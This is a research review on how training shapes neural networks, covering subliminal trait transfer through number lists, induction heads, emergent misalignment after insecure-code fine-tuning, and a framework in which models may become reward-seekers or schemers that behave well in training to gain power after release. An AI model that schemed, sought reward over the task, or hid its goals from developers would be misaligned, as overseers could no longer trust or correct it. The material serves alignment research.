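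Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the critics have not settled whether representations converge as a whole. Applying the correction to the best match over all layers can itself remove a trend. At fixed layers, larger language models were still more like vision models in their overall geometry than smaller ones were. Part of the drop that Koepke and colleagues found is also unsurprising, because the ten nearest images out of 15 million are much closer than the ten nearest out of 1,024, which makes the test stricter.

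Another difficulty is that similarity between networks can arise without learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random weights scored as more similar to each other than trained ones did. The similarity between trained models lay mostly in how they process their input, and was strongest on hard problems where their reasoning failed. Researchers need to test untrained networks before attributing a match to training, as in comparisons between networks and brains.

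Shi and colleagues suggest that the objective and the learning rule determine which parts of the geometry will agree across runs of the same recipe. For example, a linear network can be trained to compress its input and then reconstruct it. Stretching the compressed version in one direction and shrinking it back at the output does not change the reconstruction. The objective therefore does not determine the internal distances, and they agree between runs only if the training procedure favours one solution. Shi and colleagues proved this for that network and proved a related result for another simple model, but several of their predictions failed for networks that did not meet the proofs' assumptions.

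### Starting weights and hidden signals

If the starting weights can matter this much, a description of the recipe has to include them. Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, suggests that it also has to describe the data in unusual detail. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A "teacher" model is told to love cats and then continues lists of three-digit numbers. The researchers discard any output that contains anything but numbers and train a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes names cats far more often than it did before this training.

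Cloud and colleagues explained this by the starting weights that teacher and student share. The core of the argument is short. Suppose both models start with the same weights, and the teacher's weights then change by a small amount δ, which gives it the trait. On any input, its output changes by about Jδ, where J records how strongly each weight affects the output. If the student takes one step of gradient descent towards the teacher's output, its own weights change by

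Δ = ηJᵀJδ

The overlap between the two changes is δ·Δ = η‖Jδ‖². This is a square, so it can't be negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher (or stays where it is) whatever the input is about. The result holds for all the weights taken together, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular trait will carry over. It also doesn't strictly apply to the experiment above, where an instruction produced the trait and the teacher's weights didn't change.

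*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) shows that traits can pass from teacher to student without a shared starting point, which earlier work by Cloud and colleagues had suggested was necessary. The earlier work found no transfer between models with independent starting weights. In the 2026 paper, traits passed between models that had not yet had chatbot training, even when teacher and student differed in starting weights, data, size or architecture. The derivation describes one way for a trait to spread, and there must be others.

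The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues trained most of their students with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. In one setting, where the trait was a love of wolves, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. The share was only 12.9% when they removed the standard opening instruction that the student had seen in training. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, although *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* reports transfer without LoRA. The two studies used different kinds of model, which may explain the disagreement.

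Both studies show the risk of summarising training data by topic. "Lists of three-digit numbers" accurately describes what the students saw, but it leaves out what changed them. Nief and colleagues found that the seed used to generate the numbers affected the outcome much more than the seed used to train the student.

A network's history can also affect how it works inside without leaving a trace in its output. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar and colleagues (2025) compared small networks that each draw one picture. Some had evolved over many generations as people picked the pictures they liked, and others had learned to draw the same pictures by gradient descent. The two kinds of network differed dramatically inside. Kumar and colleagues call the trained networks' representations "fractured", because they handle a single regularity, such as the symmetry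 of a face, in separate pieces, and "entangled", because they mix unrelated things together. The evolved and trained networks differed in much more than their seeds, so the result doesn't measure how much chance contributes. But it shows that you can't infer a network's mechanism from its output alone, even when the output is complete and perfect.

### What the seed leaves unexplained

A recipe that doesn't specify the random seed still reliably determines coarse properties, such as a model's accuracy on familiar questions and the kinds of information it represents. It determines the range of possible behaviours on unfamiliar inputs and how common each one is. It sometimes also determines the mechanism, as when constant attention leads to the Pizza algorithm, but rarely what a single unit does.

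Researchers usually have too few runs to learn how common an outcome is. Even if a quarter of all seeds produced a different behaviour, ten runs would all show the usual one about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰), so ten matching runs can barely rule out exceptions that common. If 100 runs all agreed, researchers could rule out exceptions in more than about 3% of seeds. Nobody trains a large commercial model 100 times, so its developers have to test the one they have for any behaviour that might vary, and look inside it if they want to know the mechanism.

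The two PolyPythias runs that went wrong had seeds 3 and 4, and most other seeds would have avoided the problem, so in that sense the seed made the difference. But knowing the seed doesn't explain why the runs went wrong. The number 3 has no property that makes training unstable, and the same seed caused no such trouble in the smaller models. An explanation would have to identify what in those starting weights, or in that order of documents, made training unstable.

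## Watching properties form during training

Comparing finished networks can show that two training runs ended differently, but not when they diverged. To find that out, researchers need checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Naomi Saphra, who compares training to evolution, thinks that anyone who interprets a network should also look at its checkpoints.

### Just-so stories and leftovers

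In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), Saphra argues that researchers who study only finished networks are prone to find a striking pattern and invent a purpose for it. Saphra compares this to a mistake Europeans made about cuckoos for centuries. They believed that a cuckoo's egg honoured the nesting bird by giving her a chance to show Christian hospitality, which fitted what they saw, since the bird fed the cuckoo chick more eagerly than her own. This became hard to believe only when Darwin and others asked how such behaviour had evolved, and it turned out that the cuckoo was tricking the host.

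A trait can exist without being useful now. It may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, or a side effect of something else. It may also have mattered only as a step towards a later trait, as light-sensitive cells had to come before complex eyes. Tinbergen treated how a trait developed and what it is good for as separate questions. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes a small transformer in which the first layer's attention heads (the parts that decide which earlier tokens to draw on) at first helped produce the output directly. By the end of training, cutting their direct route to the output lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. Someone who found that route in the finished network could easily have overestimated its importance.

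Saphra still holds this view in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), where she says that most interpretability researchers ask how a model works, while she asks why it works that way. She gives the example of image networks with units that respond strongly to a single class, such as cats. Networks performed better when researchers prevented them from developing these units, even though the units look essential. Switching off a unit in a finished network doesn't establish what the unit does either. If a model gets worse at French without it, the unit may do something for French, or the rest of the network may simply have become entangled with it.

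Checkpoints once helped Saphra avoid a mistake. Her co-authors had found that text classifiers trained from different seeds fell into clusters that generalised differently, but one cluster might have consisted of slow runs that would eventually join the other. Checkpoints showed that networks near the centre of a cluster became more firmly attached to it as training went on, although some others moved to the better cluster.

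The Gradient's essay concedes that causal claims need interventions. Saphra's later post *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* uses another bird to explain why. The prinia lays eggs with markings unique to each mother, which early naturalists took for camouflage. A rival explanation was that the markings help her spot a parasitic finch's eggs. The best evidence for this comes from species that spread to islands without such parasites and gradually lost their markings. The equivalent for networks is counterfactual retraining.

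### Attention that follows syntax

Saphra and others did this with BERT, which learns by filling in hidden words. Some of BERT's attention heads specialise in grammatical relations, such as the link between a verb and its object. Earlier researchers had found these heads in finished networks and shown that removing them did more harm than removing other heads. But across 25 copies of BERT trained from different random seeds, the strength of this syntactic attention did not correlate significantly with the loss or with grammatical ability.

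Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, retrained BERT with three random seeds and measured both properties during training. They measured syntactic attention by counting how often the attention heads picked out the word that a given word grammatically depends on. They tested grammar with pairs of sentences, only one of which was acceptable, so guessing would be right half the time. Syntactic attention rose sharply about 20,000 steps into training and then levelled off, and immediately afterwards the grammar scores began to climb steeply. The loss fell sharply throughout this period, which lasted until about step 30,000.

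To test whether the attention mattered, they added a term to the objective:

L = L(hidden words) + λ × (attention to grammatical neighbours)

A positive λ penalises syntactic attention and a negative one rewards it. After 100,000 steps, the averages over three seeds were:

| Treatment of syntactic attention | Loss | Grammar test |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
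| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

Rewarding syntactic attention made both it and the improvement in grammar appear earlier, and penalising it throughout training prevented both jumps. This is much better evidence of a causal link than the order of events alone. But the networks without syntactic attention still scored well above chance, so Chen and colleagues go too far in concluding that it is necessary for grammatical ability. They accept that these networks eventually learned other ways to handle some of the grammar. The penalty also makes BERT less likely to use the words most relevant to the hidden word, which could harm grammar whether or not specialised heads matter.

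The last row of the table shows that syntactic attention also has a drawback. With the penalty on, the loss dropped suddenly at around step 6,000, well before syntactic attention would normally appear. BERT had apparently learned another strategy, perhaps one that relies less on which words are close together. If the researchers lifted the penalty before this drop, syntactic attention appeared sooner and more strongly than usual. If they lifted it much later, syntactic attention never jumped. Lifting it during the drop produced the worst networks.

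The two strategies compete, and BERT normally learns the syntactic one before it can benefit fully from the other. However, the gain from a brief penalty was small and was no longer significant after longer training.

### Induction heads

The best-known structure that appears abruptly during training is the induction head, which continues a pattern that has occurred before. Suppose a story has mentioned "the Dursleys", whose last two tokens are "Durs" and "leys". When "Durs" comes up again, the induction head attends to the token that followed it last time and makes the model more likely to predict "leys".

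This takes two attention heads in different layers. The earlier head records at each position which token came just before it, so the position of "leys" records that "Durs" came before it. The later head, the induction head, attends to a position with that record and raises the probability of the token there. The procedure works even on random sequences, so the model can't have memorised the continuations.

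Olsson, Elhage and colleagues proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning in large language models. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Early in training, the difference was below 0.15 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, it rose to about 0.4 nats, and it stayed there for the rest of training. At 0.4 nats, the model typically gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th.

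Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve had a visible bump. The pattern held across dozens of models of different sizes, except those with one layer, which can't form ordinary induction heads and never became much better at in-context learning. Individual predictions changed as one would expect. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, models got better at predicting "Dursleys" but worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because every earlier "Mrs" had come before "Dursley".

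All of this evidence is correlational. Olsson and colleagues point out that the models may have learned to combine layers in general at this moment, which would make both induction heads and other mechanisms for in-context learning possible. They also had only about 15 checkpoints for their large models, so two changes that happened at different times could seem simultaneous.

They therefore intervened in two ways. An attention head finds earlier tokens by comparing a "query" from the current token with a "key" at each position. The team first changed the architecture so that each key could include part of the previous token's key, in a proportion learned during training. A head could then find the token after "Durs" without help from an earlier layer. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it sooner. Second, the team removed heads from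 trained models. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. In small models that also had other kinds of layer, the heads clearly contributed, but it was less certain that they accounted for most of it. The team didn't remove heads from its largest models, so its claim about those rested mainly on correlation.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduces a toy transformer to 19 adjustable quantities, three of which together make up an induction head. When training could change only those three, the head still formed, slightly faster than when all 19 could change, which rules out a broader change in the network as the cause.

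### Finding stages with the local learning coefficient

In both cases, the researchers knew what to look for because earlier work had found it in finished networks. Developmental interpretability, a research programme, aims to detect important changes without knowing in advance what they are. One of the programme's typical questions, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), is which stages of development come before a certain mechanism.

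Its main tool is the local learning coefficient, λ (unrelated to the λ in Chen and colleagues' penalty). It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe. The coefficient measures how tightly the data pin down a network's weights. Take all the nearby settings of the weights whose loss is within a small amount ε of the current loss, and let V(ε) be the volume they fill. As ε shrinks, the volume shrinks roughly as

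V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

With a single weight w and a loss of w², the settings within ε of the minimum run from −√ε to √ε, so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, it is flatter near the minimum and λ is 1/4. If the weight has no effect on the loss, λ is zero. Making ε 10,000 times smaller shrinks the range 100-fold in the first case, tenfold in the second and not at all in the third. With two weights and a loss of (u + v)², λ is still 1/2, because a rise in u can cancel a fall in v. A network with a low λ is therefore simple in the sense that many changes to its weights make little difference to the loss. Researchers estimate λ from the average rise in loss, using the same kind of sampling as for susceptibilities.

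The theory gives a reason to expect stages in an idealised Bayesian learner, which assigns probabilities to all possible weights and updates them as data arrive. After n examples, most of the probability is on the region with the lowest value of roughly nL + λ ln n, where L is the average loss. If one solution has a loss 0.01 lower than another but a coefficient λ that is 10 higher, most of the probability will stay on the simpler solution until about 9,100 examples, then shift abruptly to the more accurate one. Gradient descent is not a Bayesian learner, and nobody has worked out exactly how the two are related, so researchers have to test whether real networks behave this way.

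Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked the coefficient in a two-layer language model with about 3 million weights. They placed a boundary wherever the coefficient briefly stopped changing, and then looked for what the model had learned between boundaries:

| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | The model learned which token tends to follow the current one |
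| 900 to 6,500 | It learned common sequences of three or four tokens and began to use their positions |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Heads that record the previous token began to form |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads formed and in-context learning improved |
| After 17,000 | The team found no significant change |

The boundaries were meaningful, since the team had drawn them without using any measure of attention or grammar. Other seeds gave similar stages. But the coefficient didn't show what had changed, and *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) still describes the main developments in the model's last stage as undetermined. The coefficient also fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500, so the model was becoming simpler by this measure. Deep linear networks only become more complex, because they learn their strongest modes first and then add weaker ones. Hoogland and colleagues say that no current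 theory fully explains the fall. They also leave it to future work to show that changes in the coefficient cause changes in the model, although their title uses the word "drives".

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) later extended the theory to learning from reward in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*. They predicted that an agent would progress in sudden steps from simple, poor policies to complex, good ones, and tested this with the simulated mouse that looks for cheese, which is often in the top left corner. At first the mouse moved up or left at random. It then learned to head for the corner, passing through the cheese where possible, and finally to go straight to the cheese wherever it was. At each change, performance improved sharply and the coefficient rose, as predicted. In the last stage, the coefficient drifted back down in every run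 while the behaviour hardly changed.

A stricter test is whether the coefficient can identify the parts of a large model that do a particular job. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) studied Pythia-1B, an open language model with 154 published checkpoints, in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They first used interventions to find 26 components that help the model close nested brackets, then compared the geometry of the loss around each of the 144 components with the effect of removing that component.

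In the finished model, ranking components by the coefficient gave a similar order to ranking them by the effect of removing them, with a correlation of 0.64. The correlation fell to 0.16 for brackets in natural text, where the team hadn't identified the circuit. During training, a simpler measure based on the curvature of the loss rose and fell with a component's importance, with a typical correlation of 0.51. But the correlation was almost the same, 0.50, when the team compared each component's curvature with the average importance of all components, so most of the signal came from changes across the whole model.

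An estimate closer to the learning coefficient was more specific to each component, but it hardly tracked the growing importance of the circuit's 26 components (0.09). Ji and colleagues explain that these components had mostly become stronger in directions the data already constrained, which doesn't increase the number of constrained directions. At this scale, the coefficient is more useful for detecting that a model is changing than for finding the circuit responsible.

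### When order in time misleads

Quanta Magazine quotes Saphra's reasoning that if a structure is responsible for an ability, the two should arise together. Arising together doesn't prove that the structure is responsible, though, because they can do so for other reasons. Later work on in-context learning shows how misleading the timing can be.

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function vector heads, which represent the task that a set of examples illustrates, such as naming a country's capital. They removed heads from 12 language models with up to 7 billion weights. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads while keeping the main function vector heads reduced accuracy on such tasks about as little as removing random heads did. Removing function vector heads reduced it much more.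 Olsson and colleagues had reached a different conclusion largely because they measured the gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. That gap depends heavily on copying, which helps little in naming a capital that isn't in the prompt.

Induction heads might still have been a necessary step. In the Pythia models, they appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads appeared around step 16,000. Many function vector heads had first behaved like induction heads, but none changed from function vector heads into induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt conjectured that induction heads are an early version of function vector heads, and suggested testing this by removing induction heads during training.

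Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, ran a similar test. They trained two models with a billion weights on the same text, but one model's loss excluded every token that the model could have predicted by copying from earlier in the text. These made up 31.7% of the tokens.

| Measure | Ordinary training | No reward for copying |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at repeating random sequences, step 5,000 | 93.7% | 13.3% |
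| Heads that ever strongly matched earlier patterns | 12 of 128 | 1 of 128 |
| Accuracy on 34 tasks that call for new answers | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| The same tasks, with the answer kept out of the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |

A third model, for which the loss left out the same number of tokens at random, still repeated sequences with 93.5% accuracy, so having fewer tokens to learn from did not cause the drop. When the loss did not reward copying, the abrupt change never happened, but the model still learned to do new tasks from examples at about the usual time. This ability therefore does not require induction heads to form suddenly. A weaker version of the conjecture could still be true, because one strong pattern-matching head did form gradually and may have been enough.

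A structure appeared suddenly in BERT just before grammar improved, and another appeared suddenly in language models just as in-context learning improved. The two cases looked alike until researchers intervened in training. The interventions largely confirmed the link between structure and ability for grammar, but the link did not hold for the kind of in-context learning that people usually care about.

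The order of events is better at ruling out explanations than at confirming them. In the Pythia models, accuracy on tasks given by example began to rise at around step 1,000, so function vector heads that formed much later can't explain the start of the rise. This argument depends on correctly measuring when the heads first appeared. Yin and Steinhardt had eight checkpoints per model, and a test designed for mature heads may miss early ones. Hoogland and colleagues found that the heads in an induction circuit began to work together one stage before this was visible in their attention patterns or the model's outputs.

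Each checkpoint needs as much interpretation as the finished network, and a series of checkpoints usually records only a single run. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) applied singular learning theory to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights, but left out the checkpoints after step 90,000 because the original runs seemed to have become unstable. Developers of commercial models rarely release checkpoints, so outsiders have to rely on what the developers report about training.

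## Predicting the traits of large language models

Few people can retrain a commercial language model or inspect its checkpoints, but the outline of its training is public. Developers first train the model to predict text, as described earlier. They then fine-tune it (train it further) on examples of good answers, and then use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely. With a useful theory of training, someone who knew only this outline could predict something about the finished model's behaviour before testing it.

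### Ciphers and the next-word objective

The best-known success of this kind is *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), from a team led by Thomas McCoy, who had earlier trained the hundred copies of BERT. The paper starts from the problem a language model is trained to solve, which has three components: next-word prediction, the training text, and the architecture. It predicted that models would do better when the correct answer was a likely piece of text, even in tasks where likelihood shouldn't matter.

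One of these tasks was a cipher called rot-13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet, so that "cat" becomes "png". The decoding procedure is the same for every sentence, but GPT-4 decoded 51% correctly when the answer was a likely English sentence and only 13% when it was an unlikely one. It was also much better at rot-13 than at shifting letters by two places, which is no harder but much rarer on the internet. The first section's experiment with 29 and 30 letters comes from the same paper.

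A calculation shows how the objective could have this effect. Suppose a model's letter-by-letter decoding favours the correct word over a wrong one by 20 to 1, but the wrong word is 50 times as common in that position. If the model combines the two, the odds are 50 to 20 in favour of the wrong word. If the correct word is instead 50 times as common, the odds are 1,000 to 1 in its favour. But if the decoding favoured the correct word by 10,000 to 1, the combined odds would favour it in both cases. The effect of likelihood should therefore shrink as models get better at decoding.

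The team repeated its tests on OpenAI's o1, which was trained with reinforcement learning to write out its reasoning before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024) reports much better results overall, but o1's accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. The model also wrote less reasoning when the answer was likely. A model that can run code can now decode rot-13 with a short program that works equally well for any sentence, so the cipher is no longer a good test of the strongest models.

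This doesn't refute the prediction, which concerned the difference between likely and unlikely sentences and set no limit on accuracy. *Embers of Autoregression* calls it remarkable that next-word predictors can decode rot-13 at all. However, any system that combines uncertain evidence with expectations will have the same bias. People, for example, find a smudged sentence easier to read if it says something ordinary. So although the objective would lead us to expect this bias, finding it in a system of unknown origin wouldn't reveal the system's objective.

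### Emergent misalignment

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of answers containing code with security holes, without telling the user about them. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. Experts surveyed before publication found the result highly unexpected.

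In the most informative control, users asked for the same insecure code but said they needed it for a class on computer security. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned. The code itself therefore can't explain the effect, which depended on whether the context made writing that code deceptive or helpful.

One explanation relies on what models learn before fine-tuning. *Anthropic (2026) The Persona Selection Model*, a bibliographic note on a proposal by Anthropic, summarises the idea that a model has to learn to simulate many kinds of character to predict text written by many kinds of people. Later training selects one of these characters, the assistant, and refines it. When researchers trained Claude to cheat on coding tasks, it also became misaligned in other ways. On this account, that happened because cheating implied a malicious character with other bad traits.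 The same reasoning covers the control, in which the insecure code is for a teacher, since a helpful person might well write it.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, provides some support for this from inside the network. It describes features associated with morally questionable characters. Strengthening or weakening one of them changed how often the model gave misaligned answers.

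Another explanation relies on inductive bias. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and others found that they could train a model to give harmful advice on only one subject, but they had to add a term to the objective that penalised changes in its behaviour on other subjects. Without that term, the model became harmful in general, and this general solution fitted the data better for a given size of change to the weights. The two explanations are compatible, because if pretraining has already produced a malicious character, adopting it may take a smaller change than learning an exception for one subject.

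Both explanations came after the result, and they don't yet specify which narrow habits will lead to broader changes in behavior. For example, a model trained to answer in capital letters might learn only that, or its answers might also become angrier in general, because people often write in capitals when they are angry. Researchers would have to measure how strongly the model associates the habit with other traits before either explanation could predict the outcome.

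### Why equal reward leaves the motivation open

Reinforcement learning raises a different problem, because developers reward what a model does and can't directly reward its reasons. Designers rewarded one well-known agent for collecting a coin in a video game, but it learned to run to the right. During training, running right led to the coin, so both goals earned the same reward.

The behavioural selection model, an informal account popular among alignment researchers, is meant to predict which motivations a network's training will produce. Its basic unit is the cognitive pattern, a computation inside the network that influences its behaviour. A pattern gains influence when the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it. For example, if a robot has a pattern that makes it reach for nearby rubbish, and picking up rubbish earns reward, training will strengthen that pattern. In this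 account, a motivation is a pattern that favours actions the network predicts will lead to a certain outcome. The word doesn't imply that the network feels anything.

Consider a model trained to write code, whose reward depends on how many tests the code passes and on a score from another network. Three very different kinds of motivation could all earn the maximum reward:

| Motivation | What it pursues | Why it scores well in training | What to expect after release |
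|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker | Reward, or something close to it, such as continued influence over the model's behaviour | High scores are the goal or lead directly to it | Probably continues to follow whatever seems to be rewarded |
| Schemer | Something that happens later, such as the production of paperclips | High scores help it survive until release, when it can act on its goal | Probably tries to gain power |
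| Kludge | A mixture of narrower aims, such as passing tests and pleasing the scoring network | Each aim leads to high scores where it applies | Depends on the mixture, and may differ little from training |

The table leaves out the motivation that developers want, which is to do what the user needs. If some tests are wrong, a model with this motivation will score below the maximum, because code that satisfies those tests scores higher than code that does what the user needs. Training could still produce such a model, but it will push against this motivation whenever the tests are wrong.

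Researchers can sometimes tell these motivations apart by changing the incentives. For example, developers could offer a high reward for harmful behaviour, though this test works only if the model believes the offer. A model motivated by reward will accept, but one motivated to keep its influence after release may refuse because it expects the developers to train the harmful behaviour away.

The account doesn't cover what happens when a model reflects on its own aims, or when copies of a model influence one another after release. It also fits best when developers shape behaviour with a score. Some developers instead train models on written descriptions of the character they want, and the selection involved is harder to describe. There may be far more possible schemers than fitness-seekers, since almost any long-term goal could motivate scheming, but this doesn't settle which is more likely,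 because gradient descent doesn't pick at random from all possible networks.

Training history may help determine which goal an agent adopts. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on more than 100 different sequences of tasks and observed them in over 250 new environments. They identify salient features as one of the main influences on the goal. In the coin game, for instance, the direction of travel may have been easier to learn than the coin.

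In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (2026), Betley suggests that researchers should describe language models in general this way, arguing that the current vocabulary may be holding alignment research back and that a better one might correspond more closely to how training works. Researchers usually describe what a network does and then look for its origin, and Betley's proposal reverses that order. The change would be worthwhile only if the new descriptions led to better predictions.

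### How fast a trait spreads

A simple growth law shows what equal reward leaves undecided. Let q be the share of a model's answers that have a certain trait, so that the odds of the trait are q/(1 − q). Let Δ be the average reward of answers with the trait minus the average reward of answers without it. In an idealised model of training, each step changes the odds as follows:

new odds = old odds × e^(ηΔ)

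This is the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory for two variants, written in terms of odds. With a learning rate η of 0.5, a Δ of 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 1.05 at each step.

| Starting rate | Reward advantage Δ | Rate after 100 steps | Rate after 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 60% | 99.6% |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 13% | 96% |
| 1% | 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 10% | 0 | 10% | 10% |

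When the trait brings an advantage, the starting rate mainly affects how long the trait takes to spread. In this example, a trait that starts ten times rarer takes about 46 more steps. When Δ is zero, the starting rate determines the outcome. Fitness-seekers, schemers and kludges that earn equal reward have no advantage over one another, so we can't predict from reward alone which will prevail. In practice their shares could also drift by chance, because each training step uses a limited sample of answers.

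The starting rate matters even for advantageous traits, because training can only reward answers the model produces. If a trait appears in 1% of answers and the model produces eight answers to each question, only about 8% of questions will have an answer with the trait. With plain gradient descent on a single weight that controls the trait, the log of the odds grows in proportion to q(1 − q)Δ instead of Δ, so it grows about 25 times more slowly at 1% than at 50%. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* uses a similar model to illustrate what it calls rich-get-richer dynamics, and *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that developers should therefore influence which motivations a model explores. Filtering or adding text about AI may be one way to do this, since the experiments with both changed how models behaved before any reinforcement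 learning.

Varied training may favour some motivations over others. Suppose that seeking reward works in every training environment, while each narrower drive works in only one, and that they earn the same extra reward where they work. Suppose also that there is enough training in total to multiply the odds of an always-useful strategy by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. With K environments of equal size, a narrow drive gets only its own share of the training, which multiplies its odds by e^(10/K). If reward-seeking starts out 1,000 times rarer than the narrow drive, the outcome depends on K:

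| Number of environments | Reward-seeking relative to a narrow drive, after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 13 |

Every row has the same amount of training. But variety has a limited effect. If reward-seeking had started 100,000 times rarer, it would have stayed less common than the narrow drives, no matter how many environments there were.

*Physics of RL* studies a more detailed toy model and reaches a similar conclusion. More diverse training could make up for reward-seeking being rarer at the start, and the boundary between the two outcomes was roughly a straight line on a log-log plot. A commenter on the paper points out that this depends on whether what the model learns in one environment carries over to others. The commenter adds that a motivation can also gain from improving quickly. A model that thinks explicitly about reward may start out bad at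 getting it but find effective strategies sooner.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a general framework meant to measure the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research developed it because the debate so far has relied mostly on qualitative arguments. Knowing which pressure spreads a misaligned trait would let developers address the cause instead of the symptom. The team verified the framework on several training pipelines and models.

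Such measurements could help test the toy models' prediction that more varied training favours reward-seeking. The prediction is risky, and so worth testing, because developers usually expect variety to improve generalisation. Researchers could test it by counterfactual retraining, in which they train the same starting model on either four environments or forty, with equal computing, and measure how much each version seeks reward.

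### Traits that spread without being rewarded

A trait can have an advantage even when nobody intended to reward it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, analyse such cases with the Price equation, which George Price introduced in 1970 to describe how the average value of a trait changes between generations:

change in average trait = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω × change in s]

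Here s is the amount of the trait in an answer, and ω is the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The first term is positive if the step makes answers with more of the trait more likely. The second term accounts for changes in s for a given answer. It is zero for any trait that can be judged from the text alone, because a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. It can be nonzero for traits defined by activity inside the network, because training may change how the network represents them.

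Suppose a model answers arithmetic questions that come with a hint from the user. It follows the hint in 40% of its answers, and 80% of those are correct, compared with 50% of the rest. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, whether or not the answer follows the hint. If each training step multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^0.1, the share of answers that follow the hint rises from 40% to 40.7% after one step. After 50 steps it levels off near 52%, because almost every answer is now correct and following the hint no longer gives an advantage. The growth law with a constant Δ of 0.3 would predict 75%. Forecasting a trait therefore requires knowing how its advantage will change during training.

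Soubki and colleagues first tested the equation on an artificial policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. A trait that was positively correlated with answer quality became more common and a negatively correlated one became rarer, even though the reward depended only on quality. They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on multiple-choice arithmetic with hints. The hints were right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the version, and a control version had no hints. They trained each version with three random seeds, for 100 updates per run.

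To measure sycophancy, they gave the model 512 questions with two different wrong hints. If the model chose a wrong option 30% of the time when the hint recommended it and 10% when the hint recommended another, the hint's influence would be 20 percentage points. The total change calculated from the Price equation closely matched the change they measured directly.

This agreement is only weak evidence that the equation can predict traits, because the equation follows from the definitions and so has to hold apart from sampling error. Calculating ω also requires the model's probabilities *after* the update, so the equation describes a change that has already happened. To forecast the change, researchers would have to estimate ω from the rewards alone. For small steps in the idealised model, the change in a yes-or-no trait is about ηq(1 − q)Δ, which they could calculate beforehand from a sample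 of the starting model's answers. In a real network, though, a step that changes one answer also changes others, which the idealised model leaves out.

The long-tailed widowbird's tail contributes to its success, although Soubki and colleagues open by describing it as merely correlated with success. In the experiment they cite, males attracted more mates after a researcher glued extra feathers to their tails. A better comparison is the genetic hitchhiking that the name recalls, in which a neutral variant spreads because it lies close to a useful one on the same chromosome.

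### Measuring whether models follow their grader

Several theorists argued in 2022 and 2023 that reinforcement learning might produce models that care about reward. This is hard to check because, when the grader (the automated process that scores a model's answers) rewards the right thing, a model that wants to satisfy the grader behaves like one that wants to do the task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguished the two motives by changing what models believed about the grader.

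Researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In one experiment, the first copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then received a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise they had made to a supervisor. If the first copy broke the promise more often than the second, this would show that the model was not ignoring its grader.

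The team used documents instead of stating the grader's preference in the prompt for two reasons. Some of the beliefs were implausible (one was that OpenAI's leadership insists on a certain way of writing loops), and a model might not believe them if it read them in a prompt. A capable model might also recognise the prompt as a test and do what it thought the testers wanted.

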